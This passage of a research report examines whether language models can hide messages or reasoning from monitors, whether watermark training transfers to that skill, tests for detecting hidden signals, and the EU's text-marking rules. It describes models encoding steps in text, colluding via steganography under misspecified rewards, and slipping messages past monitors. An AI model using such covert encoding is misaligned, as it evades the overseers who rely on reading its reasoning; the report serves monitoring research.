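- The monitor noticed nothing.
- The same model failed the problem when it had to answer at once.
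- It also failed after writing 400 full stops.

The full stops serve as a control, because every extra token gives a model another round of computation, even if the token means nothing. If full stops help as much as the same amount of supposedly hidden reasoning, the hidden steps don't explain the improvement.

Karpov tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini in 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate never rose above 11%, and in most combinations it was zero. Among problems where only one of the two methods worked, the dots worked on 128 and covert reasoning on none for Opus 4.6. The closest result was for GPT-5.4-mini, where the dots worked on 14 and covert reasoning on 11.

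Schulz and colleagues tested eight newer models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models hid the first few steps correctly, but their accuracy on later steps fell to chance. The researchers interpret this as messaging, in which the models worked out the early steps internally and used the text only to record them. No model did better when it hid its steps than when it answered immediately.

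Results differed on one cover task, a packing puzzle in which the model tries several ways of filling a container and reports the best. The choice of attempts is largely arbitrary, so it can carry information without harming the answer. On this task, GPT-5.5 hid all 24 steps of a computation correctly and got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models in that test failed.

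Training gave a similar split. When rewarded for correct encoding, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide messages within about a hundred steps, but its accuracy on hidden reasoning was stuck at 69% after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 100% on the packing puzzle in about twenty steps. Training on worked examples was more effective. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy on one of the tasks.

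| Model | Messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 |

To test whether the successful models used their hidden steps, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the text and let each model continue. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model returned to the correct values, and most carried the error forward. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence, because altered text is unlike anything the models had seen in training.

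### Whether hiding will stay hard

Schulz and colleagues suggest that models struggle because they have to decode the last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it and write a plausible word about something else, all in a single pass through the network. Models can do each of these separately, but combining them may need internal mechanisms that ordinary training doesn't build. This would explain why the packing puzzle is so much easier. Its choices are arbitrary, so the model doesn't have to think about the cover task and has only the other three jobs to do. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they did not design the experiments to test it.

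These abilities seem to grow with general capability. For messaging, Karpov found that the average share of numbers hidden correctly rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 9% to 20% across generations of Haiku models. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini failed at instructed marking tasks that o3-mini and later frontier models could do.

There is less evidence for hidden reasoning, but it is harder to dismiss than the low success rates suggest. In the packing puzzle, Schulz and colleagues also tried rewarding only the final answer, which is closer to how developers train models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned nothing. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% within 30 steps and began to use the hidden encoding while doing so, although no reward depended on it. Its prompt included the encoding scheme, so the model found a use for the scheme but did not have to invent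 it.

However, size alone does not determine whether a model learns hidden reasoning. Inkling, the largest model in the table above, had not learned it after twice the training it needed for messaging, while a smaller model from the same family eventually did.

Refusals make the trend harder to interpret because they lower a model's score without showing that it lacks the skill. In Karpov's test, GPT-4.1 scored higher than the newer GPT-5 models, partly because they refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers and was dropped from the test. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined to hide anything and then wrote an answer that contained part of the code.

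The strongest evidence that hiding is hard therefore comes from models that cooperated, but it is incomplete because researchers tested frontier models only with prompts, the weakest way to bring out an ability. They applied the stronger training methods to models below the frontier. Schulz and colleagues ask safety teams at the leading laboratories to try those methods on frontier models. They also recommend monitoring the parts of an agent's work where many choices are equally good, as in the packing puzzle. Variable names in code are one example.

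## Whether learning a mark teaches a model to hide messages

Training can make a model better at hiding messages, and some watermarks are also learned through training. A developer who trains an open-weight model to watermark its text might therefore unintentionally make it better at hiding information from its supervisors. To demonstrate this transfer of skill, researchers would have to show that a model hides messages better after learning a watermark than after the same amount of ordinary training.

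### A distilled mark as a fixed response

A student that imitates green lists learns to match this target at every position:

T(k) = p(k) e^(δg(k)) / Σ p(j) e^(δg(j))

Here p(k) is the original probability of token k, and g(k) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The mark enters only through g, which depends on the key and the last few tokens. Suppose one prompt contains the password "otter" and another the password "maple", and the latest word in both answers is "the". If the green list depends on one preceding token, the mark raises the probability of the same words in both answers. To hide the password, a model would have to raise the probability of different words depending on which password was in its prompt.

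A statistical test supports the view that students memorise such marks piece by piece. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, set out to tell forged watermarks from genuine ones. A student can know a token's colour only if it met that token in that context during training, so its green tokens should cluster in common phrases. A sampler with the key marks rare phrases just as well. The test has four steps:

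1. The provider uses the key to find the colour of every token in the text.
2. It looks up how often each token occurs together with its preceding tokens in a large collection of web text.
3. It calculates the rank correlation between colour and frequency.
4. It gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the text, generates a new watermarked continuation and compares the two correlations.

The last step is necessary because genuine text can also show a correlation. Common phrases often leave only one plausible word, and that word's colour is a matter of chance.

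At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 86% of 1,000-token samples from students whose green lists depended on one preceding token, and 91% when the lists depended on two. It detected all of the 2,000-token samples. These students had apparently learned particular word combinations instead of a general rule. The finding may not extend to smoother rules such as OpenMark's, and the researchers suspect that a student could avoid leaving the trace by learning the lists adaptively.

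Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a learned mark, which also suggests that the mark is a shallow habit. But a watermark detector measures only whether the favoured words still appear. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) tested whether modified open models still left a detectable mark, not whether they had become better at hiding information. A model could therefore lose its mark and still keep some related skill at hiding information.

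A fixed mark could still carry a message if the model learned to control it. The model could send one bit per paragraph to anyone with the key by choosing whether to mark each paragraph. Distillation never rewards a student for switching the mark off, so it provides no incentive to learn this control. A student might still be able to switch the mark off when asked.

### What changes when a detector takes part

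Co-training looks more like practice in secret communication, because it rewards a model when a partner network recognises its text. Schulz and colleagues used a similar arrangement to train a model directly to hide messages. In one version, the model designed its own code and a fresh copy of it decoded the text. The reward was higher when the copy recovered more of the message, and lower when a separate monitor found the text more suspicious. The model quickly learned to pass messages.

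The co-training method in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yao and Liu, 2024) had no such monitor. Its detector learned to separate the model's text from human writing, and could mostly do so before the model was changed. On news-like text from Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on the unaltered model had an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.999 after co-training. Co-training made more difference for the smaller OPT-1.3B. With the threshold set to catch 99% of that model's texts, the share of human texts wrongly flagged fell from 34.6% to 0.9%.

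The method does discourage conspicuous marks by penalising the model for drifting from its original probabilities. This makes the mark harder for everyone to find, the partner included. A hidden message doesn't have this problem, as the earlier example of four equally likely words shows:

- To leave a mark, a model might always favour the first two words, with a combined probability of 0.89. In 20 such choices it would pick one of them about 18 times instead of 10, and anyone with the original model could notice.
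- To send random-looking bits, it would favour one pair or the other depending on the bit, so each pair would still come up half the time.

The reward for a bare mark pushes the model away from ordinary text, whereas an ideal hidden message leaves the overall distribution of text unchanged. This gives some reason to doubt that learning to produce a mark helps a model hide messages. The reason is weak because real models hide messages crudely and may use the same mechanisms for both tasks.

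There is better evidence that training can produce hidden signals nobody intended. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) reports that badly specified rewards can lead models to collude through steganography, and that neither monitoring nor paraphrasing fully prevents it. One of its methods updates the weights with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used in co-training. This is only weak evidence that co-training has the same effect, since developers also use PPO for ordinary training on human preferences.

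A reader commenting on a forum post about *Hidden in Plain Text* suggests that the message and the text were already subtly linked, and that training built on this link. The detector's high score on unaltered Llama 2 text is consistent with this suggestion. If the reader is right, such training may amplify the model's existing tendencies without creating a general ability to encode messages.

Some learned codes extend beyond their training examples. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, a model answered questions about the beliefs and intentions of characters in stories and was penalized for writing the characters' names in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell at first, then recovered as it replaced the names with codes. It also encoded names that were missing from its training data. This transfer was within one kind of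 encoding, which the model learned under a penalty on visible reasoning, not from a watermark.

### Marks that carry a chosen message

A multi-bit mark comes closer to secret messaging because the text must vary with a payload. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) list "hidden message communication" among the uses of text watermarks in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*. They fine-tuned two copies of a 1.1-billion-parameter model to paraphrase in recognisably different ways. Code outside the models reads the payload and chooses one of the two paraphrasers for each sentence. A trained classifier then decodes one bit per sentence.

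The training reward counts correct bits and adds a score for preserving the meaning. Texts of 128 tokens carried 5.6 bits on average, and 95.6% of those bits were decoded correctly. If errors are independent, about 78% of such payloads contain no errors.

Yet neither paraphraser receives the payload. Each learns one fixed style, and the outside code provides the control that a single marked model would lack. The same paper compares this method with RemarkLLM, an earlier one that trains a single paraphraser to carry a key. RemarkLLM got 77% of the bits right with a 4-bit key, where guessing gives 50%. The task may be harder for a single model, but RemarkLLM also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

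A model trained to follow watermark instructions applies the mark itself, without outside code. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models to hide an arbitrary string from the prompt in an innocent-looking answer by spelling it out with the beginnings of sentences. This is training in message hiding, whatever the developer's purpose. It is unknown whether the skill would carry over to encoding schemes outside the training set.

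| Training | What determines the signal | What reads the signal during training | What discourages a conspicuous signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green lists | The last few tokens | Nothing; the student copies a teacher | The teacher's own probabilities |
| Co-training with a detector | The prompt and the text so far | The paired detector | A penalty for drifting from the original model |
| Two paraphrasers | A bit held by outside code | The paired classifier | A reward for preserving the meaning |
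| Instructed marks | A key in the prompt | A detector with the key | The teacher's probabilities in the first stage |
| Training to hide messages | A message in the prompt | A program or a copy of the model | A monitor's suspicion score |

### Tests that tell the mechanisms apart

An auditor with the weights can tell whether a watermark comes from the sampler or the weights by generating text with a plain sampler and fresh randomness. Only a mark in the weights will remain. A second check is to change the sampler's key and generate new text. The sampler's mark will match the new key, but a mark in the weights will still match the old one.

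Neither test can find a message whose code the auditor doesn't know. To find one, the auditor has to change the information the model has and check whether its answers to unrelated questions change. This can take many samples. If a secret in the prompt raises the frequency of one word from 50% to 52%, even an auditor who knows which word to count needs about 9,800 answers with each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level.

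Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at what readers can do with a text instead. They compare a receiver that knows the code with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The auditor gives both a task, with and without the text, and measures how much the text helps each of them. The difference is the steganographic gap:

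gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 90% correctly and the sentinel 55%. Their gains are 40 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 35 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.875, the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use.

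This measure works even for a perfectly disguised message and needs no sample of innocent text for comparison, but the result depends on the task and on the sentinel. A message about tomorrow's plans produces no gap if the task is to answer arithmetic questions, and there is also no gap if the sentinel can decode the message. The measure can also give a positive result for an ordinary watermark, because someone with the key can tell which model wrote the text better than a reader without it, if that is the task.

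| Test | Mark from the sampler | Mark in the weights | Message from the policy | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampler with fresh randomness | Vanishes | Stays | Can stay | Signals with an unknown code, or ones that appear only on certain prompts |
| New sampler key | Matches the new key | Matches the old key | Doesn't depend on the key | A provider that claims to have changed the key but hasn't |
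| Different secret in the prompt | No link to the secret | A fixed mark has no link to the secret | Varies with the secret if the message concerns it | Messages about anything else; it also can't separate intent from accidental leaks |
| Steganographic gap | None unless the task concerns the text's origin | None unless the task concerns the text's origin | Positive if the task needs the hidden content | Messages irrelevant to the task, or ones that the sentinel can read |
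| Common and rare phrases compared | Same pattern as new text from the provider | Distilled marks are stronger in common phrases | No clear prediction | Short texts, direct edits and students that learn adaptively |

### An experiment that would settle the question

To test for transfer, researchers could train several copies of one open model in different ways. They would test each copy's ability to hide messages before and after training, using the same tests for all copies.

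| Copy | Treatment | What the copy is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct edit of the output layer | Shows the effect of a mark without any training |
| 2 | Distillation of green lists | Tests the effect of learning a fixed pattern |
| 3 | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of unmarked text | Control for copy 2 |
| 4 | Co-training with a detector | Tests the effect of a partner that reads the signal |
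| 5 | PPO with an unrelated reward and the same drift penalty | Control for copy 4 |
| 6 | Direct training to hide messages | Checks that the tests can register an improvement |

The two controls are necessary because a single control could not match the amount of training in both methods. Gu and colleagues distilled marks with about 164 million tokens. Xu, Yao and Liu trained Llama 2 7B on about 640,000 tokens, in 5,000 steps of one 128-token text each.

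The tests should use codes unrelated to the marks. They should cover both passing on a known message and hidden reasoning, since Schulz and colleagues found that models learn these at very different speeds. On a second reasoning task, a shell game with five cups, three of their models needed 2.4 to 4.6 times as many training steps for hidden reasoning as for messaging, and two others had not learned hidden reasoning when training stopped. A gain in messaging alone would be weak evidence that a model could hide its reasoning.

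A program should score the messages, because a reading model can miss a message that is there or report one that isn't. In two of the tasks that Tailor and colleagues studied, the reader's result disagreed with a check of the prescribed letter positions in 353 of 2,400 texts. The score should also give credit for partial success, because an all-or-nothing score could miss a small improvement. On one task, GPT-5.4-mini put every letter in the right place in only 210 of 400 texts, but it got 78.2% of the positions right on average.

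The tests also must not be too hard. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that the models tested could not get short messages past a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could when given an unmonitored scratchpad and a code agreed in advance. Without such help, every copy might score zero, and the tests would not detect any transfer.

Learning speed is a more sensitive measure. After the first round of tests, the researchers would train every copy to hide messages and count the steps to 95% accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 steps in one experiment by Schulz and colleagues. If a co-trained copy needed 300 steps and its control needed 500, co-training would have given the copy a head start, even if both had failed the first tests. Repeating the tests after fine-tuning had removed the marks would show whether any advantage remains without them.

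The researchers could also ask each marked copy to write one paragraph with the mark and one without. A copy that succeeded would be able to control its mark, which it would need to do to use the mark to send a message.

An experiment needs about 1,560 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50% at the 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to repeat each treatment several times, because two training runs can differ by chance. A null result would apply only to the model sizes and methods tested. Most co-training experiments have used small models, which may be unable to hide messages well whatever their training.

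No published study appears to have made this comparison. Schulz and colleagues come closest, because they train the same models on messaging, illegible reasoning and hidden reasoning, and compare how quickly the models learn each one. But their main experiments train each behaviour separately, so they don't measure whether learning one speeds up another, and none starts from a watermarked model. Much of the material needed for the comparison is already public. Schulz and colleagues have released their code and results, Xu and colleagues have released their co-training code, and Gu and colleagues have released models that carry distilled marks.

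## Which provenance needs each mechanism can meet

Whether learned marks make a model better at hiding messages matters in practice only if someone needs a learned mark. Since August 2026, European law has given providers a strong reason to mark text, and we can infer a lot from its requirements about where the mark has to come from.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. They must add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that the system generates, and make the output detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Providers outside the EU can have the same duty if people use the output inside it. A separate rule,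 Article 50(4), requires organisations that publish deepfakes and some AI-written texts to label them visibly.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a later amendment extends the deadline for adding the marks to 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

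The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which outputs need a mark. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Output | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Text written in answer to a prompt | Yes |
| Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
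| Corrected grammar and light polishing | No |
| Translations | No |
| Source code, including comments that are an integral part of it | No |
| Single words, captions and labels | No |
| Chain of thought | No |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No |

The Act also exempts systems used only for scientific research and those that the law authorises for investigating crimes.

The rule doesn't cover chain of thought, so no provider has to put a hidden signal into the reasoning that supervisors read. A sampler can stop marking while the model reasons and start again when it answers. A mark in the weights can't be turned off this way and would normally appear in the reasoning too.

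The law doesn't require a payload either. The European Commission describes the mark as information about how content was made, not about who made it, and says that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, also places techniques that encode longer messages outside the scope of Article 50. A zero-bit watermark is therefore enough, and a hidden tag that identified the user would go against the Commission's guidelines.

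### The Code of Practice for text

Providers can use the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. The Code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. Providers that sign it accept these rules for text:

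- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs an imperceptible watermark. Very short text is exempt.
- Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, generally needs digitally signed metadata as well as a watermark.
- A provider may also log its outputs, but a log alone is not sufficient.
- The provider has to offer a detector. For watermarks in free-form text, it may limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

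A passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, is barely long enough for detection. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of this length and 20 of them are watermarked. At the rates OpenAI reports for textGrain, the detector would correctly flag 16 essays and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of its flags would be false.

This is a good reason to keep the detector away from people who would treat a positive result as proof. But restricting access is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. Under the guidelines, providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content, while the Code lets them withhold the text detector from most of those people until better methods exist. For now, ordinary readers may get no direct benefit from a text watermark.

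The Code also sets no minimum success rate for detectors. It calls for low error rates and lets providers rely on their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais therefore considers it uncertain whether OpenAI's watermark satisfies the law.

In the Code, an "imperceptible" mark is one that a reader doesn't notice. It doesn't have to be cryptographically undetectable. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their detectors work together. They can run a shared detector, provide a standard way to query one another's detectors, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use. The signpost would openly reveal that the content is marked.

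A signpost would reduce false accusations. If a checker sent each text to 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unmarked text would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With a signpost, the checker needs only one detector. But a signpost in plain text would be easy to delete, and someone could copy it into text that has no watermark.

### What "model level" means in the Code

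The treatment of open-weight models changed while the experts were drafting the Code. The first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights during training. Puccetti's study, completed in January 2026, also recommends a separate approach for these models, "structural marking". The final measures for providers do not require training a mark into a model.

The Code encourages companies that supply models to "implement watermarking at the model level" and help other companies integrate it into their systems' inference process. Inference is the ordinary running of a model, including the sampler's choice of tokens. The Code defines "model watermarking" as a watermark introduced during inference rather than added to finished text.

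"Model level" here describes who supplies the mark. If a company builds a customer-service chatbot on another developer's model, that developer can provide the watermarking code and the detector, so the company doesn't have to develop its own. SynthID-Text meets this description without changing any weights. The guidelines would also allow a mark in the weights, since they let providers apply marks at the level of the underlying model, but they don't require the model to learn one.

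Under the guidelines, an open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50's marking requirement. A model on its own is outside the article, although the European Commission encourages its developer to support marking. For models that pose systemic risks, marking may be part of the safety measures that other provisions of the Act require.

A company that offers a chatbot based on an open-weight model has to mark the chatbot's text, and it can use an ordinary sampler-level watermark because it runs the sampler. If someone instead downloads the weights and generates text at home, the developer who published only the weights has no duty to mark that text, and the Act's labelling duties don't cover purely personal use. The law therefore requires no mark in the one setting where a mark would have to be in the weights.

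### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark

Google built SynthID-Text into Gemini before the European rules applied. The United Nations University, citing industry coverage, says Google uses the SynthID family of watermarks for text, photos, audio and video.

Anthropic and about 190 other organisations had signed the Code by August 2026. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because, by its own account, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Engadget reports that OpenAI switches its watermark on by default only in the EU and plans to release the technology as open source.

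| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text marked by default | Output of supported Claude models in all products, including through cloud partners | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU |
| API customers | Marked by default | Can switch the mark on for selected models, anywhere in the world |
| Access to the text detector | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and some companies that need to check their own output | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
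| Limits that the company states | Short, heavily edited, paraphrased or translated text | Short, edited or translated text, mathematics and recipes |

OpenAI's choice leaves a large gap, because text that ChatGPT writes for someone in New York carries no mark by default, even if it later appears on a French website. The optional mark for API customers fits the law's structure more closely, because a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's model is itself a provider and must make sure its output is marked.

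Such a company can't assume that the model's developer has dealt with the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, is one of the six older models in Anthropic's warning about sampling settings. A customer who lowers its temperature to get more predictable answers could lose the mark and would still be responsible under Article 50.

Both companies also warn against reading too much into a positive result. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* quotes OpenAI's warning that a watermark can't show "how much human judgment, editing, or creativity went into it". Anthropic's detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Neither company's watermark identifies the user.

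### Matching the mechanism to the need

The table gives the mechanism that asks least of the model for each common need.

| Need | Least demanding mechanism | What it misses | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a chatbot or API | Watermark in the sampler | Short, predictable or heavily edited text | Nothing |
| Files | Signed metadata | Copies that have lost the metadata | Nothing |
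| Copied excerpts | Watermark in the sampler | Short excerpts, or excerpts mixed into other text | Nothing |
| Code and short answers | Log of outputs | Deleted records; text that someone else could have written word for word | Nothing |
| Proofreading | Log of outputs, if anyone needs a record | How much the person wrote | Nothing |
| Text from an open-weight model run by its user | Direct edit of the weights | Text from altered copies and from older, unmarked models | Nothing |
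| Marking by a customer without the sampler | The customer's own log or signature | Text that has left the customer's records or files | Nothing |
| Catching undisclosed use without the sampler | Instruction hidden in a document | Users who find the instruction or rewrite the answer | Nothing new, but it has to follow the instruction |
| Detecting training on a model's output | Watermark in the sampler, with stored examples | Training on text that the provider hasn't kept | Nothing; the other model picks up a trace |

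A sampler-level watermark is the obvious choice for text from a hosted service because the provider controls the sampler. Its main weakness is that editing the text makes it harder to detect. According to OpenAI figures reported in Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter of them lowered it to 17%. Desmarais adds that these tests used passages of 400 tokens.

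Xiang Li, a co-author of OpenAI's technical report, told Desmarais that changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions, as it does with green lists. A rough calculation supports this. If detection scores follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and about 37% survived the heavier one. If every changed word disrupted three positions, the surviving shares would be 73% (0.9³) and 42% (0.75³).

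Robustness to editing also has a drawback. Puccetti points out that if a mark survives small changes, someone can add harmful content to a marked text and make the provider look responsible. Inserting "not" into a sentence of medical advice reverses its meaning but barely affects the watermark.

**Files.** Signed metadata can reveal such a change without hiding any information. The provider's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file's contents, attaches a statement that an AI system produced them, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the contents have changed since. Publishing that key doesn't help a forger, but publishing the secret key of a SynthID-Text watermark would let anyone imitate or evade the mark.

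Anthropic and OpenAI both follow C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata. The metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots as possible causes. Combining the metadata with a watermark helps when the loss is accidental, but it doesn't stop the attack that Puccetti describes, since the attacker can strip the signature, change the text and leave the watermark in place.

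Puccetti recommends metadata for sensitive documents such as AI-generated medical reports. This makes sense where a hospital sends and receives the original file. The hospital then needs to know whether anyone has changed the report, which a watermark can't show.

**Copied excerpts.** Copying text out of a file removes the metadata, so only a mark in the words can follow the excerpt. Unmarked text around it then dilutes the signal. In the green-list example, 200 marked tokens contain 130 green ones on average, which gives a z-score of 4.2. If someone pastes them into an essay with 800 unmarked tokens, the whole essay has about 530 green tokens, and the score drops to:

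z = (530 − 500) / √250 ≈ 1.9

A detector can look for the excerpt by testing every 200-token stretch separately. But a 1,000-token essay has 801 such stretches, and each test could raise a false alarm. If these are treated as separate tests, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 3 in 100,000 would require a threshold of about 5.4. An average excerpt would then need to be about 320 tokens long to be detected, compared with 178 for a single test.

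**Code and short answers.** European law doesn't require a mark on either, and both often have too little entropy to carry one. Anthropic says its watermark can still appear in parts of a program where the wording is arbitrary, such as comments.

A provider can instead keep a log of its outputs, or of their fingerprints, and later check whether a given text is in it. This doesn't require any freedom in the choice of words, so the log can include even a one-line program. But a match proves little if many people would write the same code. For example, if a student submits a standard sorting function, the log may contain an identical one that the model wrote for someone else.

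The Code's privacy rules limit logs further. A provider that logs text for this purpose may store only outputs, must delete them once they have served that purpose, and must give users control over what it keeps and for how long. A user who plans to pass off generated text as their own could presumably use that control to prevent a match.

Logs make more sense when one institution runs the whole system. Puccetti expects schools to increasingly use closed AI systems whose logs teachers can read. Pupils know about the log, and the teacher can see what the system wrote instead of inferring it from statistics. The log still can't show what a pupil did with a different chatbot at home.

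If a model proofreads a person's essay and corrects ten words, a sampler can mark only those ten words. The law exempts such light editing, so a missing mark is acceptable here. A log of only the model's outputs would contain the corrected essay but not the original draft, so it couldn't show how much the person wrote either.

The guidelines exempt translations, but Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word. A researcher who writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it could therefore get a positive result even though the work is entirely their own. A detector can't correct this, because the translation did come from Claude.

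When people run an open-weight model themselves, directly editing its weights is the least demanding way to mark its text, although fine-tuning weakens the mark.

This is the only need for which training might offer a real advantage. Much longer training and OpenMark's joint training both made learned marks last somewhat longer, but detectors still missed many marked texts after fine-tuning, so developers can't yet depend on these marks.

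A company that buys text through an API, without access to the sampler, may only want to document which text came from the model. It can keep its own log or sign its files. If the text has to carry a mark after someone copies it, the company can ask the provider to turn on its watermark, or use a method such as Bahri and Wieting's, which marks text by choosing among samples from the model. The model doesn't do the encoding in any of these cases.

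Conference organisers who want to catch reviewers using a chatbot have fewer options, because the reviewer chooses the chatbot and has a reason to hide its use. They can plant an instruction in the manuscript, as ICML did. Two fixed phrases in the review are enough to catch the reviewer, so the chatbot doesn't need to be able to encode statistical signals.

**Training on a model's output.** A provider that suspects a competitor of training on its text can test the competitor's model for traces of its watermark if it has kept the marked texts. A provider that deletes its customers' outputs quickly would need another source, such as marked answers it generated and published itself as bait. Article 50 is not relevant to this use, which protects the provider's business and does not inform readers about a text.

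### Whether unmarked open models defeat the purpose

Anyone who wants unmarked text can download an open model and run it without a watermark. Critics can therefore argue that Article 50 burdens honest users while the people it is meant to stop switch models. The European Commission says the transparency rules are meant to reduce deception, manipulation at scale and fraud, and people who organise such campaigns have the motive and skill to switch.

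The objection is strongest against anyone who treats a missing mark as evidence of human authorship. The example uses 1,000 texts, half of them machine-written, and a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. The table shows what happens as writers move to models without a mark.

| Share of machine-written texts that carry a mark | Texts flagged | Human-written texts among those flagged | Machine-written texts among those not flagged |
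|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 365 | 1% | 22% |
| 50% | about 207 | 2% | 38% |

As more people switch, the detector finds fewer texts and a negative result becomes less informative, but a positive result remains almost as reliable. Marking the output of mainstream services can therefore still help a platform estimate how much text comes from them, or help an AI developer keep its own model's output out of new training data. It also catches people who don't bother to hide their use of AI, as the hidden phrases did at ICML.

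The reply works less well for determined deception. A propaganda campaign that runs its own model will leave no mark, and text watermarks can't restore trust in the information ecosystem to the extent the guidelines suggest. Marking ordinary chatbot text may also make unmarked propaganda look more human.

Requiring developers to train marks into open-weight models would do little to solve this problem. Unmarked models already downloaded would remain usable, and a campaign with enough skill to run its own model could also fine-tune a marked one to remove the mark. The rule would mostly add marks to text from people who use an open model without modifying it, which a direct edit of the weights can already do.
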